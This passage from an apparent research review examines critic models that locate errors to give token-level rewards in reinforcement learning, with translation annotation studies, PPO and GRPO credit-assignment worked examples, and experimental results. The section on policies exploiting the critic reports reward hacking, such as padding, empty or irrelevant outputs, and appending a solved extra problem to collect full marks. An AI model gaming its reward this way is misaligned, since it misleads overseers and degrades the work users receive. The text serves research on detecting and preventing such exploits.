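Hurried annotators miss serious errors as well as trivial ones. In Popov and colleagues' comparison of ESA and RATE, the conference's annotators marked 0.22 major errors per segment, while unhurried linguists marked 1.74. A follow-up, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models more fairly. Three professional linguists independently marked 600 translations from English into Russian. Two served as the reference, and the researchers scored the third against them in the same way as the models. Marked spans needed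 to share only one character to match.

| Who marked the translations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third linguist | 44.3% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Assessors without translation training | 47.1% | 39.3% | 42.8% |
| The conference's annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a standard MQM prompt | 43.0% | 24.6% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with a tuned prompt | 46.2% | 51.5% | 48.7% |
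| Three models combined | 45.8% | 60.3% | 52.1% |

The conference's annotators were more precise than anyone else but found only about an eighth of the errors that the linguists marked. A critic that found all of those errors would appear to raise many false alarms if researchers scored it against the conference annotators' marks.

But GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt found about half as many of the reference errors as the third linguist did. Noise in the reference can't explain this, because the linguist was scored against the same reference. Tuning the prompt removed the shortfall. The tuned prompt defined each category, gave examples of faulty passages and included translations that linguists had marked together. With it, GPT-5.4's recall for serious errors was 74.7%, compared with 65.3% for the third linguist.

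GPT-5.2's average F1 fell from 39.3% to 37.0% when the researchers gave it examples based on the conference's marks, but rose when they gave it examples that the linguists had agreed on. So besides making a critic's score misleadingly low, noisy human marks can make its marking worse when they are used as examples.

Several things may have favored the tuned models. The researchers work at Yandex, which built the system, and they compared prompts on the same translations that they used for the final scores. The examples also taught the models the conventions of linguists who used the same scheme as the reference. Although the models found errors as well as an expert, they were worse at predicting which of two translations had the better MQM score. The third linguist was right 75.3% of the time, and the combined models were right 69.3% of the time.

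Results from the 2025 competition also suggest that errors in the reference annotations do not fully explain AIP's disagreement with them. Excluding the four language pairs in which many translations were unusable, AIP covered 16% of the characters that the first annotator had marked, while the second annotator covered 29%. If people had only overlooked errors, a good critic would have had low precision but high recall. Some of the first annotator's marks were probably mistaken, but this would have lowered the second annotator's recall as well as AIP's. Part of the difference presumably arises because AIP was instructed to mark the smallest faulty string, whereas people often mark longer passages.

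Both explanations are partly right. Models with standard prompts miss errors that experts mark, but the conference's scores exaggerate how far behind the models are. For English to Russian, a good prompt and a careful reference were enough to close the gap, but this may not hold for Maasai or Egyptian Arabic.

A larger set of human marks would not solve the problem by itself. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human marks for WMT26 comprise 561,481 spans, but only 19% of the combinations of segment and translation system have marks from more than one pass. For the rest, researchers can't compare how well a model agrees with one person to how well a second person does.

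Using several models as a substitute for a second person has limits too. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026*, agreement between models predicted whether a mark matched the reference with a score of only 0.70 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combination of three models for English to Russian worked better, presumably because the models proposed different errors. It raised recall by about nine points over the single tuned model, but no combination can recover an error that none of its models marked.

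## How a located error becomes a token or span reward

A critic's findings are text, but the algorithm that trains the policy needs a number for every token. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit and blame for a result among tokens or steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts language model critics in their own category because classical reinforcement learning has no direct counterpart to them. Converting a critic's findings into numbers is mostly routine, but small choices in the conversion change what the policy learns.

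### The procedure

1. The policy writes an answer.
2. The critic returns a list of errors, each with a quotation and a severity.
3. A program finds each quotation in the answer, notes the characters where it starts and ends, and works out which of the policy's tokens cover them.
4. The program gives those tokens a weight that depends on the severity. All other tokens get zero.
5. It adds the score for the whole answer to the last token, and subtracts from every token a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
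6. The training algorithm turns these sums into an update of the policy.

For step 2, the prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) asks for the smallest span that still identifies the error, copied exactly from the translation, and a severity of minor, major or critical. Step 3 follows *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which locates the characters first because the critic and the policy may split the same text into different tokens.

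For step 4, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, tried several sets of weights. The set based on MQM gives correct text 0, a minor error −1, a major error −5 and a critical error −25.

After step 5, the reward for token *t* is

*r*ₜ = *aS*ₜ + *bδ*ₜ − *β* log(*π*(*y*ₜ) / *π*₀(*y*ₜ)).

*S*ₜ equals the score for the whole answer at the last token and zero at every other token, and *δ*ₜ is the weight from the critic. The researchers choose *a*, *b* and *β*. When Cao and colleagues trained a policy to write positive text, they set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0.2 so that the score for the whole text remained the main goal.

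The last term compares the token's probability under the current policy, *π*(*y*ₜ), with its probability under the starting model, *π*₀(*y*ₜ). If training has raised the probability from 25% to 50%, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and with *β* at 0.1 the token's reward falls by 0.07. Wu and colleagues include this penalty to keep the text fluent.

### Reward-to-go and advantage

A token can lead to an error several words later, so the algorithm usually judges it by its reward-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that token to the end:

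*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount *γ* is 1 or slightly less. The policy gradient, which is the direction of the update, is the average over many answers of

Σₜ *G*ₜ ∇ log *π*(*y*ₜ).

A positive *G*ₜ makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. To reduce noise, most methods replace *G*ₜ with the advantage,

*A*ₜ = *G*ₜ − *V*ₜ,

where *V*ₜ is the reward the policy could expect from that point on. A token then gets blame only if things turned out worse than expected.

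In their simplest variant, Ramos and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by its own reward alone. This confines the penalty to the marked tokens, but it can't discourage an earlier choice that made the error likely.

### A 12-token example

Suppose the critic finds a major error (weight −5) in tokens 7 to 9 of a 12-token answer and a minor error (weight −1) in token 12. The table leaves out the drift penalty and any separate score for the whole answer, and uses *γ* = 1. Each cell gives the reward, then the reward-to-go.

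| Token | Score only at the end | Full weight on every marked token | Weight shared across the span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | 0 / −6 | 0 / −16 | 0 / −6 |
| 7 | 0 / −6 | −5 / −16 | −1.67 / −6 |
| 8 | 0 / −6 | −5 / −11 | −1.67 / −4.33 |
| 9 | 0 / −6 | −5 / −6 | −1.67 / −2.67 |
| 10–11 | 0 / −6 | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 |
| 12 | −6 / −6 | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 |
| Total reward | −6 | −16 | −6 |

When the only score comes at the end, every token has the same reward-to-go, so the algorithm can't distinguish correct tokens from faulty ones. With either way of using the critic's marks, the reward-to-go for tokens 10 and 11 no longer includes the penalty for the major error. The reward-to-go for tokens 1 to 6 still includes the penalties for all later errors, whether or not those tokens caused them.

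Ramos and colleagues give every marked token the full weight, so the penalty grows with the length of the span. If the critic had marked tokens 4 to 9 for the same major error, the penalty would be 30 points instead of 15, although the mistake would be no worse. A minor error of six tokens would lose more points than a major error of one. The penalty also depends on the policy's vocabulary, since a wrong name loses 5 points if it is a single token and 20 if the policy splits it into four.

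Sharing the weight avoids this but weakens the signal when the critic marks too many tokens. If a weight of −5 is shared equally among six marked tokens and only one is wrong, that token gets −0.83 and the other five get a total of −4.17.

Wu and colleagues instead put the whole reward for a segment on its last token. In the example, that would put −5 on token 9 and −1 on token 12, again totaling −6. Their segments are sentences or parts of sentences, so the method doesn't depend on exact span boundaries.

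The weight can also vary within a span. Wang and colleagues tried lowering it steadily from 100% at the first token to 10% at the last, which would give the three tokens of the major error rewards of −5, −2.75 and −0.5. They also tried giving full weight only to nouns and verbs. Equal weights worked better than either in their summarization test.

### What changes under PPO

PPO estimates *V*ₜ with its value network and usually blends short-term and long-term estimates of the advantage:

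*A*ₜ = *d*ₜ + *γλd*ₜ₊₁ + (*γλ*)²*d*ₜ₊₂ + …, where *d*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ.

With the shared weights from the example, suppose the value network predicts a total of −2 until token 7 appears, then predicts the remaining rewards correctly. At token 7, *d* is −1.67 − 4.33 + 2 = −4, and it is zero everywhere else. When *λ* is 0, only token 7 gets blame. When *λ* is 1, tokens 1 to 7 all get −4, and when it is 0.95, the blame fades from −4 at token 7 to about −2.9 at token 1. Tokens 8 and 9 get none in any of these cases, even though the critic marked them, because the network had already predicted their penalties.

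PPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. It maximizes the average of

min(*ρ*ₜ*A*ₜ, clip(*ρ*ₜ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ₜ),

where *ρ*ₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a negative advantage gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%, whether its weight was −1 or −25.

Wang and colleagues calculate that when *γλ* is 0.95, a reward placed on a token 20 positions before the end counts about 2.8 times as much for earlier tokens as the same reward at the end. But they hold the value network's predictions fixed when they compare a better answer with a worse one. A good value network would lower its estimate as soon as the error appeared, even if the reward came only at the end, so the real difference is probably smaller.

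### What changes under GRPO

In its standard form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If four answers to the same prompt score −6, −2, 0 and 0, every token in the first answer gets −1.63, including the eight that the critic did not mark. *OPPO* (2026) contrasts this with an ideal in which each token's advantage is the change that token makes to the expected final score. GRPO in effect spreads the total change evenly across the tokens.

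To use a critic with GRPO, researchers therefore have to add the location back. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, have a language model list the wrong steps of a math solution and define the reward for each token as

*R*ₜ = *W*₁*c* − *W*₂*e*ₜ.

Here *c* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step and 0 otherwise. With *W*₁ = 2 and *W*₂ = 1, tokens in a solution with the right answer get +2, or +1 if they are in a wrong step. Tokens in a solution with the wrong answer get 0, or −1 if they are in a wrong step. A wrong step in a solution with the right answer therefore gets more than a sound step in one with the wrong answer. The researchers chose this order so that the final answer remains the main goal.

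Averaging over all tokens can dilute a reward that applies to only a few of them. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a model that writes critiques between its own reasoning steps. It applies one of its rewards only to the critique tokens and multiplies that reward by the ratio of all tokens to critique tokens. In the 12-token example, which has four marked tokens, the same correction would multiply the reward by 3.

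### The first wrong step or every later one

Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 4. Xie and colleagues ask their critic to judge each step on its own, so steps 5 to 10 should receive no penalty if they contain no new mistakes. VPPO, described in *Know When to Stop* (2026), instead rewards steps 1 to 3 of a failed solution and penalizes everything from step 4 on.

VPPO needs only the location of the first error. But if the solution still fails, it also penalizes any step where the policy notices its mistake and starts to repair it. *Know When to Stop* similarly objects that a single dividing line doesn't fit solutions that change their answer several times. Penalizing every token after the error has the same drawback as putting full weights on a long span, because the total penalty depends on how much the policy writes after the error.

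### Credit for correct text

Wang and colleagues' critic marks good and poor passages, whose tokens get +1 and −1 respectively. Ramos and colleagues prefer weights that are all positive, with 8 for correct text, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. They favor gradual steps because large jumps in reward can destabilize training. Under these weights, the 12-token answer would earn 74 points, and any additional word would raise the total, even a wrong one. In translation, the source text limits how much the policy can reasonably add, but open-ended writing has no such limit.

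Penalties can also encourage padding. When Xie and colleagues set the penalty for wrong steps too high, solutions grew longer and the reward per token rose, but fewer final answers were correct. The policy had learned to write long sequences of simple, correct steps. In other tasks, penalties alone could instead encourage answers that make few claims, because such answers contain few errors. The score for the whole answer has to counteract both tendencies.

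### Omissions

When the error is an omission, there is nothing to mark in step 3. Wu and colleagues train a separate reward model for the completeness of the whole answer and put its reward on the last token. If the 12-token answer also omitted an important fact, and that omission had a weight of −5, the reward at token 12 would be −6 and the reward-to-go of every token would fall by 5. This is fairly sensible, because the policy could have included the fact at any point before it stopped.

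Some omissions have a position, such as a missing word in a sentence. In the grammar data that *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) uses, annotators' corrections for missing text become zero-length spans at the place where the text is missing. Such a span contains no tokens, so a training program would have to move the penalty to a neighboring token. The next token is the natural choice, because the policy wrote it where the missing word should have been.

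A critic can also attach an omission to text that is present, but this is riskier because the policy may be penalized for true statements. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critic objects that a summary omits a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected, and marks the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Their instructions allow a critic to mark phrases that are less important than what is missing. In their programming example, a missing check is easier to place, because the critic marks the loop that should have contained it.

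### Misplaced quotes

Searching for the text a critic quotes is safer than trusting the positions it states, but the search can also fail. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, point out that models tend to "fix" text as they copy it. If an answer contains "recieve" and the critic quotes "receive", an exact search finds nothing. A program can accept near matches, but then it may pick the wrong passage. If the quoted words occur several times, the critic can state which occurrence it means, but it has to count them correctly.

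Semin and colleagues propose a method that prevents copying errors. Once the model begins a quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue some passage of the input. This guarantees that the quotation appears in the input, but if it appears more than once, the program may still pick the wrong occurrence. The method also requires control over how the model generates each token, so it works only with models that developers run themselves. In the paper's tests, the most robust approach was having the model repeat the whole text with tags around the errors, but this requires much more output.

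When a quotation can't be found in the answer, the safest response is to give no reward, because a misplaced mark would train the policy on a false signal. Wang and colleagues discard such quotations. They report that these made up 0.9% of GPT-4o's quotations for code, 1.3% for summaries and 2.5% for general questions. These rates don't include quotations that matched in the wrong place.

### When the critic is unsure

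A critic can flag a step that is actually correct. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling several critiques and counting votes. One version of their rule penalizes a step only if every critique flags it, and another does so if at least half do. If each of four critiques independently flagged 80% of real errors and 20% of correct steps, requiring all four to agree would penalize only 0.16% of correct steps, but it would also catch only 41% of real errors. Critiques from the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less in practice.

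*Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses the critic's uncertainty directly. Its critic gives a probability *q*ₖ that the first error is in step *k*, and a probability *q*₀ that there is none. For a solution with *n* steps, the expected progress before the first error is

*q*₀ + Σₖ *q*ₖ(*k* − 1)/*n*.

Suppose a five-step solution has a 0.1 probability of no error, 0.6 of an error at step 3 and 0.3 of an error at step 4. Its progress is 0.1 + 0.6 × 2/5 + 0.3 × 3/5 = 0.52. If the answer key shows that the final answer is wrong, the solution gets half of this, or 0.26. All the solution's tokens share that reward.

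The method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a trivial difference in the critic's estimate has only a trivial effect. With that division, two attempts that scored 0.25 and 0.26 would get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Without it, they get −0.005 and +0.005.

The critic can also choose where to assign credit without deciding how much. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge selects a segment of an agent's run, and new continuations from that point determine how much credit the segment gets. If the judge picks a harmless segment, the continuations should show little difference. This method takes more computation, and it measures whether the segment affected the outcome, not whether it was correct.

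### Token scores learned from whole-output scores

Some models output a number for every token without having been trained on located errors. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) train a value network for a policy that refines all its tokens together instead of writing from left to right. The network makes a prediction from its representation of each token, but every token in an answer has the same training target, which is 1 if the whole answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. If the 12-token answer failed, the target would be 0 for all 12 tokens, including the eight correct ones.

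The best prediction at each position is therefore the probability that the whole answer passes, given the information in that position's representation. Since the network processes all the tokens together, the representation of a correct token can include information about an error elsewhere. If every representation contained all the relevant information, all 12 predictions would be identical. Han and colleagues use the predictions to give each position its own training signal, but they describe each prediction as an estimate of the whole answer's outcome.

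If a value network reads from left to right, its estimate after token 6 can't depend on token 7, so a sudden drop in the estimate may show where the answer went wrong. But the estimate may also drop several tokens after the error, or before the error happens.

An answer's total score doesn't show how much each token contributed. In a 12-token answer, a score of −6 could mean −6 on token 7 alone or −0.5 on every token. Comparing many answers can narrow this down, because a harmless phrase will also appear in good answers. A critic can learn some ability to locate errors this way, as Tang and colleagues' critic did when trained only on verdicts. Researchers needed solutions with marked errors to find that out.

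## What happened when models were trained on critic rewards

Locating errors is worthwhile only if it produces a better policy than a single score for the whole answer. Researchers test this by training the same model twice, once with each kind of reward, and comparing the results. Rewards that locate errors usually produce the better policy, though often by only a few points and with more computation.

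### Errors that people marked

Wu and colleagues made two such comparisons in 2023. In the first, they trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts without producing toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human annotations. One version of the model received a single score for the whole continuation. For the other, the researchers ran the detector after every sentence, rewarding decreases in toxicity and penalizing increases. If the toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.6 after the second, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.5. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the single score, so the two versions differed only in where the reward arrived.

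Over three training runs each, the most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single score. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. But they required more calls to the detector, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

The second comparison used error spans that workers had marked. The policy, T5-large, wrote paragraph-length answers based on supplied passages. The baseline was ordinary RLHF with preferences from the same workers, who took about as long per question to give preferences as to mark errors. On 200 test questions, the policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors. Evaluators found its answers more complete than the baseline's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5% of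 cases and the baseline in 24.5%. That is 61 answers against 49, a difference that could easily be chance. The workers had also sorted the marked errors into categories, each with its own reward model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of locating errors from the effect of categorizing them.

### Errors that a model marked

Later studies replaced the annotators with a model. Each row of the table compares two policies trained from the same initial model. Higher is better on every measure except toxicity, where lower is better.

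| Study | Policy | Measure | Single score | Located errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 attempts | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Ramos and colleagues | Tower 7B | Translation quality (COMET22) | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Text2Grad* | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of four programming tests | 62.5% | 66.1% |
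| Wang and colleagues, *Text2Grad* | Llama 3.1 8B | Overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| Xie and colleagues, *CAPO* | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of four math tests | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, *CAPO* | Llama 3 3B | Average of four math tests | 21.6% | 23.7% |

Cao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the critic for GPT-2 and had Llama 2 criticize its own text. They trained on 25,000 film reviews for positive tone and 85,000 web prompts for low toxicity, and their baseline was PPO with only the single score. In one comparison, the toxicity test with Llama 2, they matched the number of arithmetic operations, including the critic's, and the policy trained with a critic still did better.

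Their summarization results are harder to interpret. Training on 30,000 Reddit posts with a critic raised the average preference score from 3.25 to 3.88, but this score came from the reward model that both policies had optimized, and overlap with human-written summaries fell. Human raters partly settled whether the summaries had improved. On 200 summaries, they rated the policy trained with a critic higher for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy.

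Ramos and colleagues took their error marks from xCOMET, a specialized model that marks faulty spans in a translation and their severity but does not explain them. Their baseline was PPO with xCOMET's ordinary score for the whole translation. COMET22 belongs to the same family of metrics, so it could favor any policy trained on xCOMET. But BLEU, which only counts matching word sequences, also rose, from 45.6 to 46.9. In a human evaluation of short texts, with a different translation model, the two kinds of reward performed about equally well. On texts of more varied length, translators rated Tower's translations 2.3 points higher out of 100 when it had trained on located errors, and the advantage was larger for longer texts. This would be expected if locating errors helps, since a single score doesn't show where the errors are, and a longer translation has more places they could be.

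For *Text2Grad*, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on GPT-4o's annotations and compared training on the critic's feedback with PPO using a single score. On general questions, GPT-4o agreed with only 46% of the tokens that the critic marked as poor, and the critic found only 22% of those that GPT-4o had marked. The policy trained with this critic still won slightly more comparisons than the PPO policy on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following (34.7% against 32.4%). The quality of the annotations also mattered. When GPT-4o marked passages without first reasoning about them, the resulting policy scored 59.2% on the programming tests, below the single-score baseline.

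In the *CAPO* experiments, critics with 70 or 72 billion parameters marked the incorrect steps in math solutions, and the policies trained on about 7,500 to 9,800 problems. The baseline, GRPO with an automatic check of the final answer, was weak. It left the 7-billion-parameter model at 31.2%, compared with 31.3% before reinforcement learning. A better-tuned baseline might have closed part of the gap with CAPO. For the Llama model in the table, nearly all of the gain came from one small set of competition problems, while its score on a test of 500 problems stayed at 44.6%. The researchers also did not give the two methods equal computation, although the critic wrote four critiques of every solution.

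### Partial credit for failed attempts

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a critic with about 26 billion parameters that receives a question with a fixed list of answers and assigns each answer a probability, without writing any text. Calibration means, for example, that about 80% of the solutions given a probability of 0.8 are correct. To calibrate the critic, the researchers averaged its probabilities over different orders of the answers and then fitted two correction parameters to 1,024 labeled solutions from other models. They kept these parameters fixed while they trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with a version of GRPO.

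In the experiment behind the paper's best-known figure, the reward was only the critic's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct, and locating errors played no part. The policy trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the critic never saw their reference answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 further problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. A random reward gave 72.8%, so reinforcement learning alone did not account for the improvement.

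On hard problems, all the attempts in a group often fail, and GRPO then gets no training signal from the answer key. The policy had succeeded in at most three of its eight attempts on 1,758 of the training problems, including 823 on which it had failed all eight. For these 1,758 problems, the researchers used the critic to locate the first error in failed attempts and gave up to half a point for the progress made before it.

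As a first check that the critic could find the error, the policy retried each of 800 failed solutions four times from just before the step the critic flagged and four times from just after it.

| Who chose the step | Success from before it | Success from after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| A similar model without the special training | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 9.7% |

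The steps that the critic chose clearly harmed the solver. Some of them may still have been true, but partial credit should arguably depend on whether a step harms the solver.

The researchers then trained the policy on the hard problems for 50 steps with three different rewards.

| Reward | MATH500 | Hardest level of MATH500 | Time per training step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% | |
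| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% | 4 minutes |
| Critic alone | 74.1% | 48.9% | 13.5 minutes |
| Answer key, with partial credit from the critic | 75.7% | 52.1% | 8 minutes |

When the critic alone supplied the reward, the policy improved by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.8). This gain is smaller than in the first experiment, but it is the more relevant result for problems without reference answers. The critic was too confident on hard problems, giving solutions an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. Correct solutions received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would have given 1 and 0. The researchers suggest recalibrating the critic on about a hundred labeled solutions to hard problems.

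Adding partial credit to the answer key gave the best results, but its lead over the answer key alone was only 0.4 points, with an interval of −1.3 to 2.1. Each reward had a single training run. Evaluating the same model twice gave 74.9% and 73.9%, so the test is too noisy to detect a difference of 0.4 points. The runs also had the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. In the time the partial-credit run took, a model could have trained for about 100 steps with the answer key alone.

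### Location or just more signal?

Training with a critic gives a policy rewards in more places, along with an assessment of the whole answer. Either could help even if the critic mislocated the errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for instance, shares partial credit among all the tokens in a solution, so the position of the error determines how much credit a failed attempt gets, but not which steps the algorithm discourages.

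Adding rewards does not seem to be enough to improve the policy. Cao and colleagues gave the extra rewards to random tokens, about as many as the critic would have chosen, and the policy learned no better than without them. When Wang and colleagues labeled about 70% of the tokens in a summary instead of about 30%, many of the extra labels fell on words like "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L dropped from 0.291 to 0.196, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

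*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tests a simple rule in place of a model's judgment. Its agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. The rule rewarded every action unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier action with the same result. The agents began to look around and check their inventory more often, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. Their success rate rose at first and then fell below that of plain GRPO. A decision model gave such actions almost no credit, and training with its scores worked much better, but each setting was run only once.

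These controls rule out the idea that any extra reward will do. They don't isolate location, because random marks also remove the critic's opinion of the whole answer. Suppose a critic gives one answer a total of −6 and another 0. Two further training runs would separate the effects:

- Give each answer the critic's total at the last token. If this works as well as the original marks, the gain came from a better overall judgment.
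- Keep each answer's total and number of marks, but move the marks to random places in the same answer. If this works as well, the exact places don't matter.

Ramos and colleagues came close to the first of these. They averaged xCOMET's severity marks into one score for each translation and trained Tower on that score. Tower reached 72.4 on COMET22, compared with 74.7 when the marks were kept at their locations in the text. But location helped only with a good choice of severity weights. For English to French, with a smaller model, token rewards reached 87.2 with the researchers' preferred weights and 86.0 with the standard MQM weights, while the averaged score gave 86.1.

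The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues gives the cleanest evidence that locating errors helps, since the rewards had the same total in both versions. But the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and toxicity is easier to locate than a flaw in an argument. For mathematics, the *CAPO* study did not include a run that gave each solution a single score based on its number of wrong steps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from identifying which steps were wrong.

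GRPO can also locate some errors without a critic. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO assigns credit to individual steps whenever several attempts begin the same way. Suppose four attempts share their first step. Two continue with a wrong step and fail, and two continue with a correct step and succeed. The failures have an advantage of −1 and the successes +1, so these cancel out on the shared first step, while the wrong step gets −1 both times. The paper finds that attempts often share beginnings in practice. A critic should therefore help most when attempts diverge from the start or all fail.

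### Policies that exploit the critic

A policy can raise its reward by writing text that gives the critic less to flag. Wu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they raised the weight of the penalty for irrelevance and repetition from 0.3 to 0.4. Answers became less complete and about a quarter shorter. They also contained more factual errors, because the policy relied less on the supplied passages. When the penalty for irrelevance was removed, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and answers became about three quarters longer.

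A model can also avoid errors by making true statements that are beside the point. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding a policy for factual accuracy and detail led it to add general statements that had little to do with the question. Its measured accuracy rose, but its answers beat the original model's only 36.9% of the time. A policy rewarded for accuracy and relevance instead won 54.4% of the time, and its accuracy was 23 points higher than the original model's.

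In mathematics, some policies have stopped solving the problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training with a reward model that scores each step. One policy wrote steps that discussed how to approach the problem, which scored well, but never carried out the solution. Another learned to write very few steps because the algorithm penalized solutions with more steps. In extreme cases the output was empty, or consisted of "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday."

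To remove the incentive to pad solutions with easy steps, the paper values a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, adding three easy steps at 0.9 raises the sum from 1.9 to 4.6 but leaves the minimum at 0.1. This change does not make the step scores themselves reliable. A run with doubled step rewards still collapsed at training step 365, even though the run included a check of the final answer.

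*ScalePRM* (2025) reports an even simpler trick, in which the policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different problem with its correct solution. The reward models scored the whole response and gave it full marks. With two reward models built to judge solution steps, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. The researchers prevented this by allowing exactly one final answer and no text after it. When they instead based the reward on both the average step score and the overall verdict, the policy wrote more and more solution steps.

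Agents have more opportunities to exploit a critic's rewards because they can keep working without finishing. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video, with a judge that rewarded good conduct at each turn. After update 30, the judge's rewards kept rising while the results got worse. The agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before delivering an edit, and they did worse than agents trained only on results on all but one type of task. Reducing the weight of the judge's rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem, because the rewards could then guide early training without affecting later training.

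Using several reward models may not prevent reward exploitation. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step rewards kept rising without a corresponding rise in success. The researchers trained more reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would score exploitative behavior differently, but all of their scores rose together.

The weight given to the critic's rewards also matters. *CAPO* gives 2 points for a right answer and penalizes wrong steps. When Xie and colleagues raised that penalty from 1 to 5, the average score of their 1.5-billion-parameter policy on three math tests fell from about 30% to 26%. A penalty of 0.1 gave slightly worse results than a penalty of 1, so penalizing wrong steps helped somewhat.

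*Calibrated Decision Rewards* found no exploitation of the critic. In its main experiment, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant. Solutions became longer, but they lengthened just as much when the answer key supplied the reward. On the hard problems, the critic accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training. However, these runs lasted only 50 or 100 steps. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, a reward model that judged whole answers seemed to work well until about step 400, when training suddenly collapsed.

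A critic can also harm training when the policy isn't exploiting it, by penalizing a correct step or rewarding a change that makes the step wrong. The *CAPO* results are indirect evidence of this. With one critique per solution, the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 20.6% on the math tests, compared with 21.6% for the baseline without a critic. With four critiques and a majority vote, it reached 23.7%. The vote presumably removed many false alarms, although a single critique worked almost as well for the larger Qwen policy. A more direct test would count how often a policy abandons a correct step after the critic objects to it.

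## Whether critics keep up with stronger models

As models improve, they make fewer errors, and the remaining errors are harder to notice. Developers can also build critics from the improved models, so critics could improve faster or more slowly than the policies they review. The difference matters most once policies do work that people can't judge without help, because raters would then struggle to notice that a critic had fallen behind.

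### Avoiding, finding and checking an error

The main reason to expect critics to keep up is that finding an error can be easier than avoiding it, and checking an error that someone has pointed out is usually easier still. For example, in one artificial task from the study by Saunders and colleagues, the model has to set each of nine variables in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause is true. In the published example, the model sets *a* and *f* to false and *g* to true. The critique identifies a clause that this breaks, "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*".

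Nine variables have 2⁹ = 512 possible settings, and a solver may have to try many of them. A critic can find the error just by checking the answer against each clause, and a rater can check the critique by looking up only three values. With 100 variables, trying every setting would be infeasible, but the rater would still have to look up only three values.

If real tasks follow this order, a critic can find the errors of an equally capable policy, and a less capable rater can confirm them. Two older proposals for scalable oversight rely on the same idea. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one of them, debate, in 2018. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. A critique is like the opening of a debate in which the policy never replies. McAleese and colleagues warn that a single critique may be much weaker than an exchange of several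 rounds.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in the same year. In this method, people train a model on a task they can judge, use its help to judge a harder task, and repeat. For example, if raters could no longer judge a critic's comments, developers could train a second critic to review the first. *DeepSeekMath-V2* similarly uses a meta-verifier to check whether the problems a verifier reports exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know whether critiques would work for recursive reward modeling, or when a second round would become useful.

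Some tasks don't follow the order. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the climate. The order can also depend on the policy's answer. If the answer were that no setting of the variables satisfies a formula, a critic could refute it only by solving the original problem, which is to find a setting that does.

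### Obfuscated arguments

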